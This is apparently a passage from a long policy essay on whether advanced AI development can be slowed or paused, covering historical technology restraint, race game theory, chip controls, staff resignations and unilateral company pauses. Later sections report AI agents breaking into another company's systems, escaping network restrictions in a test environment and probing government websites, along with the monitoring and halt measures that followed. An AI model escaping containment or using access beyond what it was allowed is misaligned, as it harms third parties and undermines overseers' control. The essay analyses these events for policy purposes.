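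The essay does argue that the form advanced AI will take is fixed. Some people hope that companies will build tools that help workers rather than agents that replace them. The essay replies that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. That is a good account of what an unregulated market would prefer, but regulators can override that preference. They still require two pilots on passenger jets, although airlines would save money by using one.

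Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist says its adherents liken AI sceptics to the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms. The weavers lost, but Parliament later limited who could work in the mills and for how long, so the law still changed how people used the looms. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago similarly replies to Mechanize that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Kulveit adds that humanity is getting better at acting together, so past failures to steer technology may be a poor guide.

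Mechanize also wants to speed up full automation, which doesn't follow from its being inevitable. Hurrying makes sense only if the result will be good. The blog *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a moderate determinism, complains that Mechanize's essay spends only a paragraph and a half on whether it will be and offers no evidence.

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Grace lists technologies that seem to have developed much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The research group AI Impacts has examined three cases in detail. According to its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, they involved benefits worth hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

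One is geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year and cost only $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have kept even small experiments from going ahead. Another is nuclear power, where safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply, so the early restrictions had lasting effects. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. This might have saved more than a month during the Covid-19 pandemic, but researchers ran no such trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several.

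How far these cases apply to AI depends on who profits, how easily outsiders can see the work and how many actors would have to hold back.

| Technology | What happened | Gain to whoever builds it | Visibility | Who could build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed case | Small and slow | Low | Many laboratories |
| Germline editing (genetic changes that children inherit) | A scientist in China edited embryos and went to prison | Possibly large for clinics, slow for countries | Low | Many laboratories |
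| Nuclear power | Some countries banned it or stopped building | Large, but other fuels do the same job | Very high | Dozens of countries |
| Geoengineering | Little research | Small, because the whole world shares the benefit | High once in use | Any large country |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Very large military gain | Fairly high | Dozens of countries |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them and the Soviet Union cheated | Limited military gain | Low | Most countries |
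| Advanced AI | Undecided | Very large, and the builder can charge for it | High for data centres, low for algorithms | A handful of companies for now |

Scientists have largely refrained from human cloning and germline editing, even though nobody inspects the world's laboratories to prevent them. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord pointed out that intellectuals around 1900 widely expected people to redesign future generations as soon as they could. They would have been bewildered to learn that hardly anyone used the ability once it arrived. Ord attributes this to a change in moral norms that made scientists stop wanting to do it.

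Barnett and colleagues have a good answer to the examples of human cloning and nuclear power. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, they argue, while AI provides one within months. People have also been able to clone humans for only about one generation. Countries without nuclear reactors can burn coal or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison, because these weapons have no substitute and many countries built them.

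Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely in military value. Treaties and pressure have kept the number of nuclear states to nine, far fewer than could build a bomb. But the great powers armed themselves before restraining others, and that approach would be useless against a technology whose first use might be fatal. States can also break treaties in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it continued its biological weapons programme after signing the ban.

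AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and weapons as plausible cases it has not investigated. Even in the three it did investigate, much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk. A utility can't charge for cleaner air, whereas an AI company can charge for its model. AI Impacts also notes that for someone worried about nuclear waste, two nuclear plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Restraint as successful as nuclear regulation might therefore not be enough.

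In one respect, AI should be easier to give up than anything else in the table. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it, they have no reason to build one. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they know it is bad for them. But developers will hold back for this reason only if they believe the danger is real, and most of them think they will probably succeed.

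No case in the table combines large private profits, great military value and restraint by every country that could have gone ahead. The precedents are therefore weak evidence that people could give up superintelligence forever, but much better evidence that the date of its arrival is not fixed, since the delays lasted decades.

### When both sides would rather stop

Many people who accept that one country could slow down think rivalry will prevent it from doing so. In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that any agreement between the United States and China would be extremely unstable, because fear of falling behind would tempt each to break it. That is the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

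*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a simple model to show that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the risk. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The table gives your country's expected payoff, using 100 for winning with a safe system, −100 for losing to a rival's safe system, −1,000 for catastrophe and 0 if neither builds.

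| Your country | Rival | Payoff at a 5% risk of catastrophe | Payoff at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 45 | −120 |
| Pauses | Builds | −145 | −280 |
| Builds | Builds | −50 | −200 |

At a 5% risk, building is better whatever the rival does. Both countries build and end up with −50 each, when they could have had 0. At 20%, building is still the best reply to a rival that builds, but pausing is the best reply to one that pauses. This is a coordination game, in which both countries prefer to stop as long as each expects the other to stop. If W is the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the game changes from one kind to the other at a risk of

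W / (W + D)

which is about 9% here. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%. One commenter on the post observed that an ageing leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning that highly.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, but that does affect how much each side has to trust the other. At a 20% risk, your country should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to pause, or at least 57% likely if losing is three times as bad as in the table. With the table's payoffs, the required likelihood is 90% at a 10% risk and 10% at a 50% risk. So at risks that many researchers find plausible, a pause is in both countries' interests but needs good inspections to last.

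Inspections may be more feasible than they seem. Ord told Wiblin that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their bombers, they sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side could see them from above. Ord thinks countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips, and complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

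Some researchers model how fast countries build rather than whether they build. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, give A to the country that gets AGI first and B to the other. A careful country has a chance x of beating a hasty one, and haste by either costs both of them c. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

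(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of winning against a hasty one. The left side is then 20. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, haste only has to add two percentage points of risk before both countries prefer to be careful together.

Abraham and colleagues find that, in a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the ordinary profits from AI then matter more than the final prize. This helps only if careful development is at least as profitable as hasty development in the meantime, which is doubtful for companies competing for customers. Still, the finding is a reason to negotiate early.

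*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the winner takes everything and the two countries are level, its formula implies that each would keep to a mutual pause once it considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, the laggard would have to consider a catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad, because it has little chance of winning unless it races. If the laggard's ratio is lower than that, a cautious leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Sharing the benefits makes a mutual pause easier to keep. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, the ratio needed between level countries falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

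The model's assumptions favour a moratorium, since a country that pauses can still end up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. Two of its seven authors work at FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition. But Roussel and colleagues concede that the range of conditions favouring a moratorium currently looks limited, and they argue only that growing fear of losing control is widening it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by arguing that the assumptions that make racing attractive, above all that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also imply that a race could provoke a war between great powers.

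Matthew Barnett denies that there is a coordination problem. In a comment on natezsharpe's essay, he argues that extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else and that everyone would share much of the benefit of AI. In his view, companies race because they think the risk is worth taking, not because they are trapped. Executives do have their own lives at stake, but they can give full weight to their own deaths and still ignore those of 8 billion other people, while keeping much more than an equal share of the profits. If he is right that the disagreement over whether to take the risk is mostly about facts, better evidence could slow the race without a treaty.

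Countries also have more choices than building and pausing. Grace modelled a country that divides its effort between speed and safety, with half of its safety work also benefiting its rival. In one plausible-looking case, the country's best choice was to put everything into safety, even though its rival put everything into speed and unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. This was because a safe victory by the rival was better than winning with an unsafe system. Grace warns that the models probably aren't very good and that small changes to the numbers can reverse the result. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace accepts that AI companies are going fast and call it a race, but doubts that going fast clearly serves even their selfish interests.

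### How far governments can change the pace

The US Commerce Department's licensing order of June 2026 is recent evidence about whether policy can affect when advanced AI arrives. The order required no new law or treaty, and it led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. However, it covered who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could train better ones. It shows that a government can stop a release almost overnight, but not that it can slow research.

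Chip controls affect research more directly. Peter Barnett of MIRI notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so the US government already has considerable influence over who can train a large model. But smugglers have taken chips into China, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, so controls are more likely to slow competitors than to stop them.

Better algorithms shorten the delay that a shortage of chips causes. A developer with 7% of a rival's computing power can match the rival's latest model only once the same result needs a fourteenth as much computing. That takes about 2.4 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about eight months if they improve sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate that Barnett cites. In practice, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years, partly because their developers can learn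 from what the leaders have done.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how competitors catch up with a leading AI company. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's models. Anthropic says it found three Chinese companies doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

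All this makes it hard for any country to keep a long lead, which weakens the argument for racing. Determinists also tend to overlook that if followers arrive early because they learn from the leaders, slowing the leaders delays the followers too, though perhaps not by as much. But later chip rules cannot take back what the leaders have already released, such as published weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American law alone could not have kept them private.

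Carl Shulman opposes a pause by the United States alone, but in the discussion of natezsharpe's essay he agrees that the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have the power to stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow those governments. He thinks they would need to be much more convinced of the danger to do so than if they had no foreign rival.

### How governments could lose the option

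Whether governments can stop advanced AI may depend on when they try. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would make it harder or impossible to restrain, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training; someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, or releasing one that can survive without human help |
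| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip factories spreading to more countries; training spread across many small sites; research restrictions failing; society coming to depend on AI; a less cooperative world |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

When people call restraint unrealistic, they usually mean that governments don't trust each other or that the companies have too much influence. These are among the easier problems to reverse. A frightening enough event could change politicians' minds in weeks, but it couldn't make researchers forget a better algorithm. A government that waits for political will might therefore find that restraint would have worked a few years earlier but no longer can.

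The most important step in the argument is that even if a company deleted a dangerous model, its government might have no way to prove this to a rival. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint has to begin before anyone trains such a model, not before anyone releases it. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. That brings the deadline much closer, because companies are already trying to automate AI research.

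Nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. Governments could take steps that wouldn't stop anyone from training a model today, such as requiring new chips to report their location, encouraging companies to rent computing power rather than buy chips, and keeping chip-making equipment in countries likely to accept inspections.

One weakness is that "act early, because nobody will know when it is too late" is equally persuasive in any year, like the strong precautionary principle. It would have justified tracking chips in 2015, when there was far less to fear. The estimates behind the argument also vary widely. If algorithms improve threefold a year, governments may have years to prepare, but if they improve sixtyfold, governments may already have nearly lost the chance to control training through chips. Some of the measures also have drawbacks. Renting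 out computing power instead of selling chips, for example, would strengthen the big cloud companies. Still, the main point holds for most plausible numbers. The inevitability thesis could be false today and become true later because people believed it and did nothing.

It is still unclear whether diplomacy can move fast enough. Barnett cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, as evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. The two governments began negotiating the first treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991.

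## Whether opposition helps or backfires

An engineer can resign immediately, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. The usual objection is that resigning changes nothing because the company will hire somebody else. People raise much the same objection to a company pausing while its rivals carry on, or a state passing a law while its neighbours do not.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work, but says somebody else would take the job. Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

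Glover uses a story to answer the claim that one person's effect is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one person's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but they all still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, even though nobody could detect that share.

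The claim that somebody else would do the job is harder to answer. If the substitute would do the same work, refusing has no direct effect, and a utilitarian has to justify it by its side effects, such as the example it sets. Glover contrasts this reasoning with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Someone who accepts that principle can refuse the job whatever the consequences.

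In practice, a person who declines a job is rarely replaced by someone identical. If a company with 1,000 equally productive researchers takes two months to fill the post, and the person it hires is 5% less productive for three years, it loses about three hours of progress in total. If this delayed the whole field by three hours, and the risk of extinction were 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the extra safety research would prevent about 56,000 expected deaths, while about 21,000 people would die during the delay. But if a rival is level with the company, the field loses no time. The small size of the contribution is therefore a poor excuse for taking the job, though the existence of rivals is a better one.

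### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (October 2026) addressed researchers at the leading companies. He acknowledged that they have reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the argument that somebody worse would otherwise win, because he thinks no company is prepared to build advanced AI safely, nor is the United States or China. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

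The substitution argument works differently for safety staff than for engineers who make models more capable. Replacing an engineer with a slightly worse one slows the company down, which Bengio would welcome, but replacing a safety researcher with a less concerned one may let a dangerous model through. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a reckless launch. If 20 of them resign and one in ten of their replacements would object, the company is left with 12 objectors.

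Resignations also influence people outside the company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says the difference this time was that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon's resignation therefore owed some of its influence to colleagues who stayed. It also came soon after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, so the resignation alone can't explain the politicians' interest.

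Someone who leaves can also keep working on safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described moving to the outside evaluator METR. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, so a careful person at one company can't fix the problem. But METR depends on companies for access, and useful access is easier to get if somebody inside wants the evaluation to succeed.

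In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he defines as the view that companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously must stop even if others won't. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. As a fallback, he wants careful companies to stay ahead, stop together just before superintelligence, and use their joint lead to do alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. The fallback would no longer be possible if the careful companies stopped now or their careful employees left.

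Alexander's plan requires careful companies to be in the lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is no different from open jingoism, since both involve people who believe they are the good guys racing to build something dangerous first. He asks what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. If every company races for a lead that gives it time for safety work, none may get one, and the leading companies are already only months apart.

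In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that somebody should prepare the fallback, but expects reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out to help even the fallback on balance. That seems right for engineers who would otherwise speed up the race, but it is less clear for the few safety researchers who could stop a launch.

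### Companies and states that stop alone

The timing of a company's pause matters as much as its length. At the rates of safety progress in Bostrom's model, a company with a three-month lead and a 20% risk would reduce the risk to 19.7% by stopping for three months today, or to 14.8% by stopping for three months once it has AGI to study. The company can use its lead only once, which is the best argument for saving it until then.

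But a company that waits until the last moment may not know when that moment has come, just as METR could not tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again before its lead is gone if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving doubts that getting companies to promise to stop if others do would be simpler, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other's intentions. The same ambiguity would make it hard to decide when to end Irving's pause, for instance if a rival slowed down only slightly.

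The effect of a state law depends partly on whether companies can avoid it by moving. If Illinois banned large training runs, companies would probably build their data centres in Indiana. If it instead set safety conditions for everyone who sells AI in Illinois, companies elsewhere would have to meet them or stop selling there. Other states may also copy a law. Within ten months of California's SB 53, New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws, although New York's bill was already under way.

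If the whole United States stopped developing advanced AI, a Chinese developer would probably build it instead, and would finish later than an American one. Whether that helps depends on how careful the Chinese developer is. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk from an American system from 20% to 18%. Stopping would still raise the overall risk if the Chinese system were more than about 11% riskier than an American one finished at the same time.

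### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work twice in 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August the company was already pausing some work because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for a wider slowdown: the evidence about Astra, and a breakout OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios described a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

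The pause delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to reach the company's critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. By 11 September, Astra was on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Altman had meanwhile told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

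The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent got around the network restrictions in a test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI added two layers of protection, abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed government websites.

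While training was paused, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Training resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

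These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop, fix a specific fault and survive commercially, but much weaker evidence about a moratorium. They lasted about 25 days in total. If general safety research reduces a 20% risk by a tenth each year, 25 days of it removes only about 0.14 percentage points, so most of the benefit must have come from the specific repairs. Those repairs make it harder for a model to get out, but nobody has shown that they make a model less likely to try. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, and both pauses followed incidents. Anthropic suspended non-essential training too, but in response to its own incidents, so this is little evidence that one company's pause leads others to join.

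### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early and nothing dangerous appears, people could conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to stop when stopping would help. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks this would happen now, because AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. (Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) Decker cites OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, which looks silly in hindsight. But that embarrassment did not stop OpenAI from pausing twice in 2026. Decker's three-year estimate is also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

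Campaigners can lose credibility even without winning a pause, if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. Logically, one safe outcome should hardly count against them. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe expects a safe outcome nine times in ten, so seeing one reduces by only about a tenth the odds that they, rather than someone who said 0.1%, are right. But the public may not reason that way, especially if campaigners sounded certain. Campaigners can best protect themselves by stating probabilities and saying in advance which capabilities would be alarming.

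A pause may also move the work to less careful people. Smuggled AI chips and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme show that the danger is realistic. Decker adds that companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power, so letting the followers catch up would make everyone more reckless. Supporters of a pause answer that the followers learn from the leaders and would slow down too. Benton complains that every frontier company already underinvests in safety, which suggests that market power isn't producing as much caution as Decker hopes.

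If a pause exempts national security, AI development could move from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more destructive uses, less public oversight, possibly less competent alignment work, and a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Such exemptions are common. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems built only for military purposes. Supporters of an international halt would put military projects under the same limits and inspections. That would solve the problem in principle, but armies would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret facilities.

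Another danger is what researchers call an overhang. If governments stop large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers can make a sudden leap when the halt ends, before anyone has had a chance to adapt to the systems in between. Suppose that each year the available computing power doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a three-year halt, developers could train with 216 times (6³) as much effective computing power as before. If the halt also stopped progress in algorithms, the increase would be eightfold.

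Governments could make the leap after a pause less sudden by raising the limit on computing power gradually. Tripling it every six months would spread a 216-fold increase over about two and a half years. Some unused computing power builds up even without a pause, as it did before GPT-4. The danger is more extreme with a longer halt, because home computers could become powerful enough to run a superintelligence before it ends.

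The opposite worry is that the halt never ends. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on huge investment, which would be difficult to restart once investors lost confidence. This partly conflicts with the worry about an overhang, because if investment collapses, companies will buy far fewer chips and the leap will be smaller. If they keep buying chips, they will be eager to use them.

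Bostrom offers a psychological reason why a halt might never end. A swimmer who dreads cold water can decide each day to get in tomorrow. Likewise, if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades.

Decker argues that a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent, because nobody can prove that an AI isn't scheming. But Decker also points out that we can't prove other people understand us, and that we are content when communication works well enough. Supporters of a pause could adopt the same standard and end the pause when the evidence of safety is good enough. The danger is that they never say what evidence would be sufficient.

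### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares a pause by the leading company with a moratorium by one government and an international prohibition. They have different weaknesses.

| | Leading company | One government | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it can last | Until a rival catches up, probably a few months | Years, while foreign rivals gain ground | Decades, or forever |
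| How people could get around it | Rivals just carry on | Moving abroad or using a military exemption | Secret projects, or countries that refuse to join |
| How it ends | By itself | The government has to lift it | Several governments have to agree to lift it |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and can't become permanent. But such a pause may be too short. In his model, the preferred pause at a 20% risk is 1.3 years, which is much longer than any company's lead. To pause that long, the leader would need its rivals to join or a government to hold them back.

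If nobody can evade a prohibition, no competitor can end it, so it could become permanent. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if a mass movement makes superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons. However, politicians may not act without a mass movement.

He also describes a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This pause would last longer than a company's lead over its rivals and would end automatically. The inspections would still miss smaller sites, and researchers could improve their algorithms while the data centres are idle.

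### Pausing now or preparing to pause

Many people who doubt that a pause would work today want governments to build the means for one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the companies, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate it. The OpenAI document makes detailed proposals on cybersecurity but leaves those on pacing for later.

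Suppose a pause today has a 30% chance of holding, and two years of preparation would raise that to 70%. Preparing first is better only if the later pause has more than a 43% chance of coming in time, since 0.43 × 0.7 is about 0.3. The later pause would come too late if somebody had already trained a dangerous model, or if nobody recognised the danger when it came. Preparation also has to include deciding what would trigger the pause, because inspectors and chip trackers are useless if politicians never order one.

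The two approaches can complement each other. A two-week halt at the biggest data centres would let inspectors test whether they can tell that a site is idle, with little delay for anyone waiting for a cure. OpenAI's September pause similarly gave it time to improve its containment. But a short trial can't show whether countries would keep their word for years, when they would be more tempted to cheat.

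### Does caution about AI spread?

Some defenders of technology oppose even a narrow restriction on AI because they think it would turn the public against technology in general. On this view, people who are told "build houses, reactors and new medicines faster, but not superintelligence" hear only that technology is dangerous, and society becomes more hostile to all of it. Tyler Cowen made a similar argument during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to be infected and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread freely, because the public can take in only simple messages.

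Leaders who assume the public can't understand an exception, and so never explain it, help make that assumption true. During the pandemic, health officials first discouraged people from wearing masks, partly to save them for hospitals, and later urged everyone to wear them. They could have explained the shortage and asked people to make their own masks.

Past restrictions on technology have often stayed fairly narrow. Computing and the internet boomed in the same decades that nuclear power stalled, and scientists refrained from cloning humans while they learned to read whole genomes cheaply. If people could only speed up or slow down technology as a whole, that would be a reason to slow it down, because some invention might eventually be too dangerous to build.

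Caution is more likely to spread within a field than between fields. Someone who fears superintelligence may also come to distrust software that reads X-rays, although the two have little in common. Limits based on the size of a training run, with exceptions for medicine, are meant to prevent this, but a slogan against "AI" covers medical software too.

Decker warns that some people oppose AI because they dislike change or resent success, and that companies will treat every warning as a ploy if the movement consists of such people. Campaigners can't choose all their allies, but they can support faster progress in housing, energy and medicine, and welcome AI systems that are plainly safe. They can also say what evidence would persuade them to let a training run go ahead, which would give companies a reason to produce it.
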